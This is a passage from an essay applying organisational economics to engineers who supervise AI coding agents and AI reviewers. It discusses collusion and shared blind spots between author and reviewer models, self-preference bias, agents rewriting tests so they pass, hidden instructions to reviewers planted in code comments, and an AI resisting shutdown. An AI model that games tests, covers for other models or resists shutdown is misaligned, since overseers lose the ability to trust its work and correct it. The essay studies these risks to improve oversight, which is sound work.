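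| Arrivals per day (capacity 12) | Share of her review time in use | Average number waiting or under review | Average time until the review ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 1 | One sixth of a day |
| 9 | 75% | 3 | One third of a day |
| 11 | 92% | 11 | One day |
| 12 or more | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

Going from 9 arrivals a day to 11 increases the work by less than a quarter but triples the delay. To keep the average delay at or below a third of a day, the reviewer can supervise 11 coding agents with perfect flags instead of 15. If she has to read everything, one agent's 8 daily pull requests each take a quarter of a day on average. A second agent brings the total to 16 a day, and the backlog grows by about 4 every day.

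Real queues of coding agents' work may be worse than this. An engineer who starts several attempts at the same task will receive several pull requests at about the same time, which lengthens the wait. Adding a coding agent also differs from hiring a colleague, who can review other people's pull requests as well as open new ones.

The queue model assumes that a reviewer works at the same pace however long the queue gets. In practice, she can shorten the queue by reading less carefully, so short review delays in a company's records don't prove that its reviewers have enough time to read carefully.

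### Adding AI to the hierarchy

Several recent models add AI to a hierarchy of this kind, and their predictions for the span of control differ. Ide and Talamàs treat AI as computing power that can imitate a person with a given amount of knowledge, and they assume that computing power is abundant and human time is scarce. In their model, an autonomous AI can do the work itself or advise others, and a non-autonomous AI can only advise.

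The effect of autonomous AI depends on how much it knows. If it knows about as much as an ordinary worker did before AI, the most knowledgeable people switch to supervising AI. The remaining human workers get help from less knowledgeable managers, some of them former workers, and firms become smaller and less productive. If the AI knows as much as a manager did before AI, the least knowledgeable people ask it for help. Some former managers return to routine work, and firms become larger and more productive.

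Non-autonomous AI benefits the least knowledgeable people most, because it helps them with hard problems and doesn't compete with them for routine work. But total output is lower than with autonomous AI. Ide and Talamàs conclude that a government deciding how much autonomy to permit faces a trade-off between output and equality.

The span over AI workers follows Garicano's formula. In an earlier version of the paper, Ide and Talamàs scale difficulty so that an AI with knowledge *z* solves a share *z* of problems. The span is then 1/(*h*(1 − *z*)), which grows tenfold as *z* rises from 0.9 to 0.99. They also consider a case where computing power is so plentiful that AI attempts every problem first, and people who know more than the AI handle the ones it can't solve.

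That case looks much like a curator workflow, with two important differences. A supervisor in the model is useful only if she can solve problems that the AI can't, whereas an engineer who knows less about programming than her coding agent may still notice that it has built the wrong thing. The model's AI, like Garicano's workers, also never gives a wrong answer that could be mistaken for a right one, as a coding agent can.

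Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, model a firm whose AI gives plausible but wrong answers at a fixed rate. These wrong answers are worth nothing to the firm. A worker solves the problems he knows how to solve, uses AI for some of the harder ones, and takes the rest to a manager. The firm chooses how knowledgeable its workers should be, and pays more for those who know more.

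In one numerical example from Xu and colleagues, a firm without AI hires workers who can solve 80% of problems, and each manager supports 6.25 workers. If the firm adopts an AI that can attempt a fifth of the problems a worker can't solve and is wrong 10% of the time, it profits more by hiring cheaper workers who can solve only 67% of problems. Even with AI, these workers need a manager more often than the previous ones did, so each manager supports only 4.8 of them. If the AI's error rate drops to 5%, the firm hires workers who know even less, and each manager supports 4.6.

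Xu and colleagues call this deskilling. It doesn't always narrow the span. In the same example, with an error rate of 10%, the span widens again once the AI can attempt more than about a third of the problems that workers can't solve.

They then suppose that managers check every answer a worker produces with AI. If a check takes a quarter as long as helping with a problem directly, the span in the example is 4.7, almost the same as without checks. If it takes three quarters as long, the span rises to 5.8. Longer checks make it worth hiring workers who can solve 78% of problems and so rely less on AI, which leaves managers with less to do. But checks this long also lower profit, so the firm would have no reason to introduce them unless a regulator or customer insisted.

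This form of deskilling may matter less for coding agents. In the main model, workers use AI as a tool, and the firm saves money by hiring workers who know less. When a coding agent does the whole task, there is no such worker to replace with a cheaper one. The firm could save money by hiring less knowledgeable reviewers, but the model can't show the drawbacks, because its managers know everything and every check catches every error.

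*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) gives the most optimistic result for the span of control. In Farach's model, each subordinate takes up a fraction *c* of a manager's capacity, so the manager can supervise 1/*c* subordinates, and AI lowers *c*. In Farach's newsroom example, an editor can coordinate about 3 reporters without AI and 20 with a certain amount of it. For an organisation with 400 workers, the formula then gives two layers instead of five. Farach cites a study of more than 3,100 American public companies, which found that the companies had fewer layers of management after adopting AI.

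The model also covers a person who directs AI agents, each of which needs prompting, monitoring and integration with the rest of the work. AI makes these tasks easier, so the person can direct more agents. In Farach's model, skilled managers may benefit much more than others. If this effect is strong, the same AI that raises the best editor's span to 20 raises the span of an editor half as skilled to only about 5.

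| Model | What AI changes | Can wrong work pass as right? | Effect on span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ide and Talamàs | Who does the work and who helps | No | Depends on what the AI knows |
| Xu and colleagues | How much workers need to know | Yes, unless a manager checks it | Can narrow at first, then widens as the AI can do more |
| Farach | The cost of coordinating each subordinate | No | Widens |

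Much of the disagreement comes from what each model holds fixed. Ide and Talamàs, like Xu and colleagues, keep the time a manager spends on each question constant, while Farach keeps workers' knowledge constant and assumes that AI makes coordination easier. That assumption directly implies a wider span. It is reasonable for writing prompts and tracking progress, but less so for review if the reviewer still has to understand the code herself. To read everything from 15 coding agents in 360 minutes, the reviewer would have to cut the average review from 30 minutes to 3.

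### Whether coding agents know when to ask

Recent tests suggest that coding agents are poor at judging when to ask for help, which is part of what Garicano's formula requires. *CONTRA* (2026) compares ways of getting a coding agent to ask about unclear requirements. The simplest is to let the model decide whether to ask, but agents using this approach often fail to ask necessary questions. An agent may also ask questions that the requirements already answer or that are irrelevant to the task.

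*CONTRA* proposes a method that searches widely for possible questions and then filters them, aiming to ask about points that would change how the program behaves. It was compared with other methods on a benchmark called ClarifyCodeBench, with at most five questions per task, and had the highest F1 score with coding agents built on each of four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. F1 combines the share of necessary questions that the agent asks with the share of its questions that are necessary. The method also found more of the necessary questions than the coding agents Claude Code and OpenHands did with the same underlying model.

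Both parts of the F1 score, recall and precision, matter for the span of control. A missed question can lead to a faulty pull request with no flag, and an unnecessary question takes up the engineer's time. The improvement with the same model suggests that a company can safely widen the span by changing the procedure around a coding agent, without waiting for a better model, though newer models may also ask better questions by themselves. The result fits the earlier survey, in which developers interrupted coding agents mostly to correct misunderstandings.

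*SWE-Clar* (2026) tests whether coding agents can build new software for a client whose written requirements are incomplete. The agent first reads the materials and questions a simulated client, another AI system that has the full requirements. A third AI system checks each reply before the coding agent receives it, so that a misleading answer doesn't spoil the test. The coding agent can start writing the software only after it decides it has asked enough.

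The agent then receives two scores, one from acceptance tests of the software and one from questions about the requirements. Comparing them shows whether an agent that built the wrong thing had failed to learn what the client wanted or had learned it and still gone wrong. The test also gives the agent an advantage, because its instructions tell it to clarify critical details such as inputs and outputs. An engineer assigning an ordinary task may not include that reminder.

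Both benchmarks concern questions about requirements. Review by exception also depends on whether a coding agent can recognise a fault in work it has finished, and an agent could be good at one and bad at the other. A team can estimate how many faults its own agents fail to flag by spot-checking a random sample of the unflagged work.

This takes time, however. Suppose that the reviewer has 15 coding agents, which together submit 120 pull requests a day. Of these, 12 are faulty, and the agents flag only 6 of the faulty ones. She spends half her day on the 6 they flag and the other half on 6 chosen at random from the remaining 114. Even if she recognises every fault she sees, she will find an unflagged one only about every three days. After 20 working days, she will have found about 6 of the unflagged faulty pull requests and merged the other 114 or so.

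## What happens when a second AI does the reviewing

The engineer with 15 coding agents has no time to read most of the 114 pull requests a day that the agents don't flag. An AI reviewer could read all of them. She would then depend on a supervisor's reports, which include only what the supervisor notices and passes on. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) examines what happens to such reports when the supervisor and the subordinate can make private deals. The working paper became a journal article in 1986 and started a large literature on collusion in organisations.

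### An inspector who samples a worker's pieces

In Tirole's main example, a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty, and the principal sees only that he delivers them. She can't tie his pay to their true quality, partly because faults are discovered too late. So she hires a production engineer as supervisor, who checks a sample of fixed size and reports how many pieces are faulty. The engineer can forge evidence to report fewer faulty pieces than he found, but not more, because the worker would challenge an invented fault.

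If the principal can see every payment, she doesn't have to pay the supervisor extra to report honestly. She pays him the same wage whatever he reports, just high enough that he takes the job. He gains nothing by lying, so she can rely on his report as if she had taken the sample herself. She then cuts the worker's pay when the sample contains faults, so the worker takes more care.

Suppose the worker can secretly reward the supervisor, and loses $200 in pay for each faulty sample reported. If he offers the supervisor $100 for a clean report, both are better off than if the supervisor told the truth. The principal might respond by paying the supervisor a bonus for each faulty sample he reports. A bonus of $150 isn't enough, because the pair still gain $50 from a clean report. A bonus of $300 makes the supervisor report truthfully, but the pair then gain $100 from each faulty sample, so the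 worker has a reason to make bad pieces. Tirole proves that no payment scheme solves this when the principal observes only delivery, so she does better not to hire the supervisor.

These secret rewards are rarely money, because money leaves evidence. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in French state organisations usually sided with their workers and had less trouble in their workshops as a result. Defence contractors give jobs to officials they have dealt with, and can say they hired them for their talent. Nobody can enforce such an understanding in court, so it usually lasts because the two sides expect to keep dealing with each other.

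### Keeping a supervisor honest

Several of Tirole's remedies shorten that relationship. Large organisations rotate supervisors between posts, and some bring in consultants or independent auditors, who see less than the firm's own foremen but have less to gain from protecting anyone. Anonymous refereeing at academic journals has the same advantage, since author and referee deal with each other only once.

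A principal can also give the supervisor less to decide. If a foreman has no power to excuse absences, workers have no reason to do him favours in return for one. But he must then apply the rule even when he knows it makes no sense. Tirole offers this as one reason organisations become bureaucratic. A repository that blocks every merge until a fixed set of tests passes works in a similar way.

The supervisor is useless in the example only because the principal never sees anything related to quality. If she later learns how many pieces customers return, she can make the supervisor's pay depend on that number, so that covering for the worker costs him money. If he doesn't mind risk, she can charge him a fixed sum and let him keep all the profit and bear all the loss, and collusion then costs her nothing. Most supervisors mind risk and would want more pay for bearing it.

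Software companies can observe such an outcome, since some faults that get past review later turn up in use. But Tirole notes that a supervisor who reports a subordinate's mistake may also be admitting that he supervised badly. An engineer who approved a faulty change has the same reason to keep quiet about it.

### Reports that nobody can verify

*Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) is about a supervisor whose reports the principal can't verify. The subordinate knows his own production cost, while the supervisor has only a rough indication of it. To deceive the principal, they have to agree on terms, but the supervisor doesn't know how much the deception is worth to the subordinate. The supervisor tries to keep as much of the gain as he can, so they sometimes settle on a report that isn't the best one for them jointly.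 The principal can exploit this friction, so supervision keeps some of its value.

Supervision has no value if the supervisor knows nothing about the cost. It also has none if he knows the cost exactly, because he and the subordinate can then agree on the best lie every time. The principal does best with a supervisor who partly knows the cost. She does equally well if she deals only with the supervisor and lets him set the subordinate's terms.

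The economist Roland Strausz showed in 1997 that a principal may gain by delegating monitoring even if she could do it just as well herself. When she does the monitoring, one contract has to give the subordinate a reason to work and give her a reason to check. If she hires a monitor, she can use a separate contract to give the monitor a reason to check.

### Faults withheld and faults unseen

Tirole distinguishes what a supervisor observes from what he reports, and a supervisor who colludes misreports what he has observed. An AI reviewer has no use for a bribe or a future job, so it would need some other motive to collude, such as a preference acquired in training for approving the work of similar models. Even without a motive, it can fail to observe a flaw because training gave it the same blind spots as the coding agent that wrote the change.

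The two causes need different remedies. Using a new session of the same model for the review ends any agreement between author and reviewer, but they still have the same blind spots. A more capable reviewer finds more faults, but that doesn't help if it doesn't report them.

Self-preference, a tendency of models to favour their own output, is the closest thing to a motive that researchers have measured. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. On average, each placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, and knowing who had written it did not explain the difference. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate their own earlier output, including code, more favourably than identical output attributed to another model.

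That result is a reason to hide the author's session from the reviewer, as the Claude Code team does, but the benefit may be small. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors, all produced with Claude Opus 4.6. The same model's F1 score was 28.6% when it reviewed them in a fresh session and 27.1% when it reviewed them in the session where it had written them, and the difference was not statistically significant.

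For code, much of the apparent self-preference comes from style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku preferred its own solution to one by DeepSeek 75% of the time, while two other judges preferred Claude's about 64% of the time. When only one solution had a documentation string, Haiku chose that one 84% of the time. After the researchers gave all the code the same style, they found no significant self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adds that a model may prefer its own answers because they are better, and that early studies didn't separate this from bias.

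What a coding agent writes about its own change can also influence a reviewer, even if the two aren't colluding. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, describe a bug in the browser-testing tool Selenium that every AI reviewer they tested endorsed, because a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what the code was meant to do, though the code didn't do it. *The End of Code Review*, which argues for replacing human approval, warns that an attacker could exploit this trust by hiding instructions to the reviewer in a comment. A team can reduce the problem by having the reviewer judge the code before it sees the author's description.

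### What a second reviewer adds

Shared blind spots matter because they determine how much a second reviewer adds to the first. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of bad changes that two reviewers miss, and *ρ* the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 if the misses are independent and, for two equally accurate reviewers, 1 if they always miss the same changes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share that both miss as:

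*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If each reviewer misses 20%, this comes to 0.04 + 0.16*ρ*.

| Correlation *ρ* | Bad changes both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

If two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, a second reviewer that catches 80% of all bad changes catches only 40% of those the first let through. The same arithmetic applies when the first check is the coding agent's own. An agent usually tests and corrects its work before submitting it, so the remaining faults are mostly ones it failed to recognise. A reviewer that tends to miss the same kinds of fault will catch fewer of these than its overall record suggests.

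Adding a second reviewer also causes more good changes to be rejected. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of good changes and either can block a merge, the team rejects 19% of good changes when the reviewers' mistakes are independent and 14.5% when their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Different language models make the same mistakes much more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third for random picks. The overlap was greater between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded another, it accepted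 wrong answers that it would also have given.

Adding more AI reviewers brings quickly diminishing returns because their errors tend to overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges, so together they provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

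A reviewer from a different model family helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. Each model's accuracy mattered more. For the reviewers in the table, the same fall in correlation would reduce joint misses from about 10% to 8%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each reviewer's miss rate from 20% to 15% would reduce joint misses to about 7%.

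Two experiments on reviewing show that results depend on the reviewer's ability as well as on using a different model. In Song's experiment, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from adding a stronger reviewer. On the code alone, Claude's fresh-session reviews scored higher than any other model's.

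In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Xiang, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) review solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer couldn't run anything and returned either the original program or a corrected one.

| Author | Correct without review | After review by Claude | After review by Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
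| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Codex reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired 3 and broke 13. A team that used Codex only to get an independent opinion would have ended up with worse software, at least if it let Codex rewrite the code.

Some shared mistakes come from the specification rather than from shared training. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who found that programs written independently by people often fail on the same inputs. Among 48 programs written by coding agents, the paper reports 429 cases of coinciding failure, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. It traces these failures to a few weak points in the specification. Taking a majority vote among several programs still reduced failures considerably.

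If an engineer's instructions are ambiguous, the author and the reviewer may misread them in the same way, even if they are different models. In the online shop example, a reviewer that sees only the original task can't tell any better than the author whether customers want refunds in the spreadsheet.

Security flaws show a similar pattern. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, had eight models review 265 real code changes, nearly all of which had introduced a vulnerability into software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the vulnerabilities. All eight missed the same 23, although fewer than one shared miss would be expected if the models' errors were independent. Shared training could explain this, but so could the difficulty of those 23 cases or overly strict grading by the AI judge.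 In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw, but the judge ruled that it had described a different problem. A team that only counted warnings would wrongly record these as successes.

### What cheap review can find

The case for AI review is that it is cheap, a team can repeat it on every change, and it finds faults that people miss. These advantages don't depend on the reviewer being independent of the AI that wrote the code. The strongest evidence comes from CRBugBench, a benchmark by Yang, He and colleagues that uses 1,000 past pull requests to open-source projects, each containing a bug that developers later confirmed. The best AI reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs in its five highest-ranked comments, compared with 47.7% for a model from five months earlier. A review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes.

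Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the merge and missed the other half. The AI reviewer found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Together, the people and the AI caught 82.1% of all the bugs. By the formula above, their misses correlate at only about 0.17, lower than the correlations between models, although the tasks differ and the benchmark omits bugs that nobody has found yet. People were better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, and the AI reviewers were better at spotting severe bugs.

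The same tests also show the limits of AI review. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code, where finding a bug more often requires knowledge of the rest of the project. Pooling five reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol raised detection by only 4.7 percentage points and cost more than five times as much as a single review. Asking for a more comprehensive review raised detection slightly more, at about the cost of one ordinary review. Three reviews by different models did no better than three by the same model.

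These figures don't include false alarms, which can be frequent. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent that could run code judged 300 short programs. It accepted none of the 157 faulty ones but rejected 18.2% of the 143 correct ones. At those rates, if only 2 changes in 100 are bad, about nine out of ten rejections would be mistakes. In 168 reviews, the agent ran only its own corrected version of the program, so it never tested the one it was judging.

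AI review is still a large improvement for the engineer with 15 coding agents. Her spot checks find an unflagged fault only about once every three days. An AI reviewer could read all 114 unflagged pull requests each day for about $340. If it catches 72% of faults in general and its misses correlate with the coding agents' at 0.36, it will find about 3 of the 6 faulty ones.

If the AI reviewer also rejects a tenth of the good changes, it will raise about 11 false alarms a day. At half an hour each, these would take nearly all of her review time. She could let the coding agents handle the reviewer's comments, as the Claude Code team often does, but she would also have to spot-check the rejections to learn how many were mistaken. *The End of Code Review* proposes requiring several different AI reviewers to agree before a change is merged. This would catch more faults but block more good changes,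 since any one reviewer could stop a merge.

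## Rewards, penalties and professional norms

An engineer who wants to know whether her coding agents' work is good must read it or have another AI read it. Managers of people often get decent work with very little checking, partly because employees who cut corners risk a penalty and many think cutting corners is wrong. It is not clear that either restraint applies to a coding agent.

### Why a few checks are enough for people

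In Calvo and Wellisz's model, random checks keep an employee working because he loses his wage if his supervisor catches him shirking. If he gains *g* by shirking and she catches him with probability *p*, the penalty must be at least *g*/*p* to deter him. For example, if skipping the tests saves him an hour and she checks 10% of his work, the penalty must be at least as bad for him as losing ten hours. If she checks 1%, it must be at least as bad as losing a hundred.

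Rare checks can be enough when the penalty for being caught is severe, such as losing a job or a good name. The management scholar William Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, notes that the punishment for cheating in a market usually far exceeds the offence, because everyone joins in punishing the cheat, not only the victim. The law also uses deterrence to reduce the need for supervision. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, cites the legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, who compared the legal duties of people such as trustees to the law on bank robbery, under which the state punishes robbers instead of searching everyone who enters a bank.

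However, a supervisor who finds a fault usually can't tell whether laziness caused it, and careful people make mistakes too. Suppose a check would find a fault in half of careless changes and a tenth of careful ones. If she checks 10% of changes, carelessness raises the chance of a penalty from 1% to 5%. The penalty then has to be worth 25 hours to deter him from saving an hour by being careless, and a careful employee loses an average of 15 minutes per task to undeserved penalties. Most people dislike this kind of risk, so the employer has to pay him more to accept it.

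Better evidence reduces this problem. In Holmström (1979), *Moral Hazard and Observability*, a subordinate who dislikes both risk and effort chooses how hard to work, and the principal can't see his choice. Holmström derives the exact condition under which adding imperfect information improves a contract based on the outcome alone. The general result, known as the informativeness principle, is that a contract should use every signal that is informative about effort. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* notes that researchers regard it as the most robust result on hidden effort. Suppose that, in the example, a check also shows whether the author ran the program before submitting it. If every careful author does so and nine in ten careless ones don't, the supervisor can penalise that omission instead. A penalty worth about 11 hours is then enough, and careful authors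 never incur it.

Employees also have to guess how closely anyone is watching. Halac and Prat (2016), in *Managerial Attention and Worker Performance*, model a manager who can recognise good work only if she has gone to considerable trouble to understand it. She can lose that understanding at any time, and the worker can't see whether she still has it. The worker's effort is *μxb*, where *x* is his belief that she is paying attention, *b* is the value he puts on recognition, and *μ* measures how readily an attentive manager notices effort.

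Suppose a worker is 80% sure that his manager is attentive, and an attentive manager would have had a 50% chance of praising his work this month. If she doesn't praise it, his belief falls to 67%, and his effort falls in proportion. Praise is then less likely even if she is attentive, because he does less that deserves it. Halac and Prat find that the manager invests in attention as his belief declines, but not enough to stop the decline, and that she eventually invests less. The decline doesn't occur when she mainly recognises bad performance.

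The model may apply to engineers who review coding agents' work for an employer. Customers never see the faults that a reviewer catches, so careful review seldom earns recognition. A company that traces failures back to the review that missed them is closer to the version of the model without the decline, but tracing also gives reviewers a reason to hide their mistakes.

### What a spot check of a coding agent achieves

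A deployed coding agent receives no wage and has no career. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey as saying that "robots don't necessarily care about money." A team can stop using a model that does bad work, but there is little reason to think that this prospect makes the model more careful with its current task. Without a penalty that matters to the agent, checking its work will not deter it from carelessness, however often the reviewer checks. Spot checks still inform the reviewer and let her fix the faults she finds, but they don't improve the work she leaves unchecked.

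Suppose 20% of careless changes and 5% of careful ones are faulty, and a supervisor checks a tenth of the work and finds every fault in what she checks. An employee who fears the penalty is careful, so 5 of his 100 changes are faulty and 4.5 remain after the checks. If a coding agent produces faults at the careless rate, the same checks leave 18 faulty changes in every 100. To reduce that to 4.5, she would have to check more than three quarters of its work.

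Kolt adds that penalties often address the wrong problem. They can correct the motives of a disloyal chief executive, but an AI system that fails at an unfamiliar task usually lacks competence. The company can still penalise the engineer who merged a bad change. This gives her a reason to read the next change but no extra time to do so.

How much she learns from a spot check is a matter of statistics. If she checks *n* random changes and finds no faults, she can be 95% confident that the true fault rate is below the value of *f* that solves:

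(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05

If no faults are found in a sample of 100 changes, *f* is about 3%. For 15 coding agents submitting a total of 120 pull requests a day, that result is consistent with three or four faulty pull requests every day. One fault among the 100 raises the limit to 4.7%, and two raise it to 6.2%. If she recognises only 80% of the faults she reads, the limit after a clean sample is 3.7%.

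The same sample can cover many coding agents at once. A clean sample of one employee's work is little evidence about his colleagues' work, so a manager who wanted this much assurance about each of 15 people would need 1,500 checks. For 15 coding agents that run the same model with the same instructions on the same kinds of task, 100 checks spread across them are enough, because a recurring fault in one is probably present in all. A better instruction can also correct all of them at once.

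The sample stops being a good guide when the model, the instructions or the mix of tasks changes. Suppose a coding agent gets 1% of routine changes and 20% of database changes wrong. If database changes make up 5% of its tasks, its overall fault rate is just under 2%, and a random sample of 100 tasks will contain no faults about one time in seven. If that result leads the team to raise the share of database changes to half, the fault rate rises to 10.5%, with the same model and instructions.

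The reviewer can guard against this by sampling each kind of task separately, but she then needs more checks. If she checks ten database changes and finds no faults, she can conclude only that the fault rate for database work is below about 26%. When a new model arrives, the old sample is weak evidence about its fault rate, so she needs two working weeks, at ten checks a day, to establish the 3% limit again.

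### How reviewers used to judge effort

Reviewers of human code had an easier way to judge it than random sampling. The programmer David Crawshaw argues in *The agent principal-agent problem* (2026) that code review worked only because reviewers could easily tell from the code how much effort had gone into it. Clear names and well-handled edge cases suggested that the author had thought about the problem. But coding agents write tidy code whether or not anyone has thought about the problem.

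Suppose a reviewer thinks an author is equally likely to have been careful or careless, and 90% of careful changes look tidy but only 30% of careless ones do. There is then a 75% chance that a tidy change is careful. Once coding agents make nearly every change tidy, that chance falls to about 50%, and she learns almost nothing from how a change looks.

Crawshaw's main complaint is about contributors who give a coding agent a sentence or two, try the resulting program for five minutes and send it to a colleague for review. They then pass the colleague's comments straight to the agent, and have no incentive to read the code or think about the comments. In this account the reviewer is the principal and the contributor is the subordinate who shirks. Unlike a coding agent, a contributor can be ashamed of their work or lose their job, so deterrence could still work if the reviewer could tell what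 the contributor had done.

For small teams whose members trust each other, Crawshaw recommends that the person who instructs the coding agent also review its code, release it and take responsibility for the result. Crawshaw's team of nine at exe.dev works this way. It chooses colleagues very selectively and spends much more time than before on tests and on automated analysis of changes. Crawshaw says the evidence that this works for small teams is anecdotal, and doubts that large companies could do the same, because their engineers don't trust one another to make sweeping changes.

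The arrangement makes one person clearly responsible, but it drops the older practice of having a colleague review every change. Crawshaw values that practice because other engineers heard about new designs and newcomers learned the team's norms from it.

Holmström's idea is still useful when there is nobody to pay, because a reviewer can use signals that separate good changes from bad ones to choose what to read. Whether the coding agent edited existing tests is probably a better signal than tidiness. The reviewer can also ask the contributor to explain a design decision in conversation, which is hard for someone who hasn't read the code.

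### Rewarding the part of a job that can be measured

The easiest thing to measure about a code change is whether it passes tests, but rewarding only what is easy to measure can make the rest of the work worse. Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) opens with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't measure. Holmström and Milgrom also mention a South Carolina teacher who gave pupils answers to a statewide test in 1989 to improve her own rating. Similarly, a coding agent can make a failing test pass by rewriting the test to match its code.

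In software, passing tests can stand for the measured task and maintainability for the unmeasured one. Maintainability is how easily people can understand and change the code later. Let *B*₁ be the value to the company of a little more effort on passing tests, and *B*₂ the value of a little more effort on maintainability. Each extra unit of effort on tests takes *k* units away from maintainability. If the tests measure the first task perfectly, the best bonus per unit of effort on it is:

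*B*₁ − *kB*₂

If *B*₁ is $100, *B*₂ is $150 and *k* is one half, the best bonus is $25. If *B*₂ rises to $200, the best bonus falls to zero. Under the model's assumption that people do part of their job willingly, a programmer with no bonus for passing tests will still do some work on both tasks. When the measure is noisy, Holmström and Milgrom reduce the bonus further by dividing it by 1 + *rσ*²*c*, where *r* is the worker's aversion to risk, *σ*² is the variance of the measurement error, and *c* reflects how quickly extra effort becomes harder.

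They also describe a homeowner who hires a builder. She can measure whether he finishes on time but not his attention to detail, without which the job is worthless to her. The best contract pays a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. With a fixed price he is willing to divide his time as she asks, but any bonus would make him focus only on the deadline.

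A similar argument applies to looking after an asset whose value is hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales revenue, but managers of company-owned restaurants typically receive no bonus for sales or profit. A manager with a large sales bonus could neglect the restaurant at the company's expense, whereas a franchisee who did so would harm his own property. The value of a codebase is also hard to measure, so a company that rewards its engineers for the number of pull requests they merge should expect the code to become harder to maintain. Coding agents increase this risk because they make pull requests so easy to produce.

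Holmström and Milgrom suggest putting easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, with strong incentives only in the first. A team could likewise assign one coding agent to write new features and another to simplify old code. This helps only if the tasks can be separated, but much of a program's maintainability depends on choices made while writing it.

Another of their remedies, when a worker's performance is hard to measure, is to forbid outside activities instead of raising the reward for the main one. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes how his work moved from bonuses towards this broader view, in which firms make extensive use of instruments other than money. These instruments are easier to apply to coding agents than pay is, since a team can limit an agent's permissions whether or not the agent has desires.

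### Whether training takes the place of pay

Coding agents receive rewards of a kind during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer's software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the scoring rule to an employment contract. Both are incomplete because their designers can't foresee every situation and can't always describe or measure what they want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw the same lesson from multitasking as critics of test-based pay: an AI system that improves at a measurable task may get worse at an unmeasurable one.

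Training therefore does part of what pay does, and can distort work in the same way. But a coding agent's training is over by the time it reaches the customer, while an employee thinks about next year's bonus as he works. An engineer who rejects the agent's pull request doesn't change how the model behaves in later sessions, unless its developer uses the rejection to train another version. She also has no say in the scoring rule, which the developer sets for all its customers. She can choose another model or write different instructions, which is more like hiring and briefing someone than paying him.

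The fixed wage that Holmström and Milgrom recommend has no exact counterpart for AI models either. It works because people are already somewhat willing to do a job well. A model's developer can instead rely on habits that the model acquired from well-written human code, and avoid rewarding test results too heavily. The developer can also have people or other models score maintainability, but these scores are a poor measure of it. The model may then learn to write code that appeals to the scorer, including the stylistic touches that AI reviewers favour.

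Giving coding agents something to lose would restore deterrence but create new problems. Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that an AI system that cared about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else, which is the problem agency law tries to solve. An AI system that valued its own freedom might also resist attempts to shut it down, a risk that saving reviewers some time does not justify.

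### Shared values and unwritten terms

Many organisations get good work from people they can neither measure well nor watch closely. Ouchi studied a company's parts division in which 22 people bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers. The division's warehouse needed about 1,400 employees, 150 of them managers. The buyers could rely largely on competing bids to reveal a fair price, which Ouchi calls market control. The warehouse relied on bureaucracy, in which superiors watch people work and check what they do against written rules.

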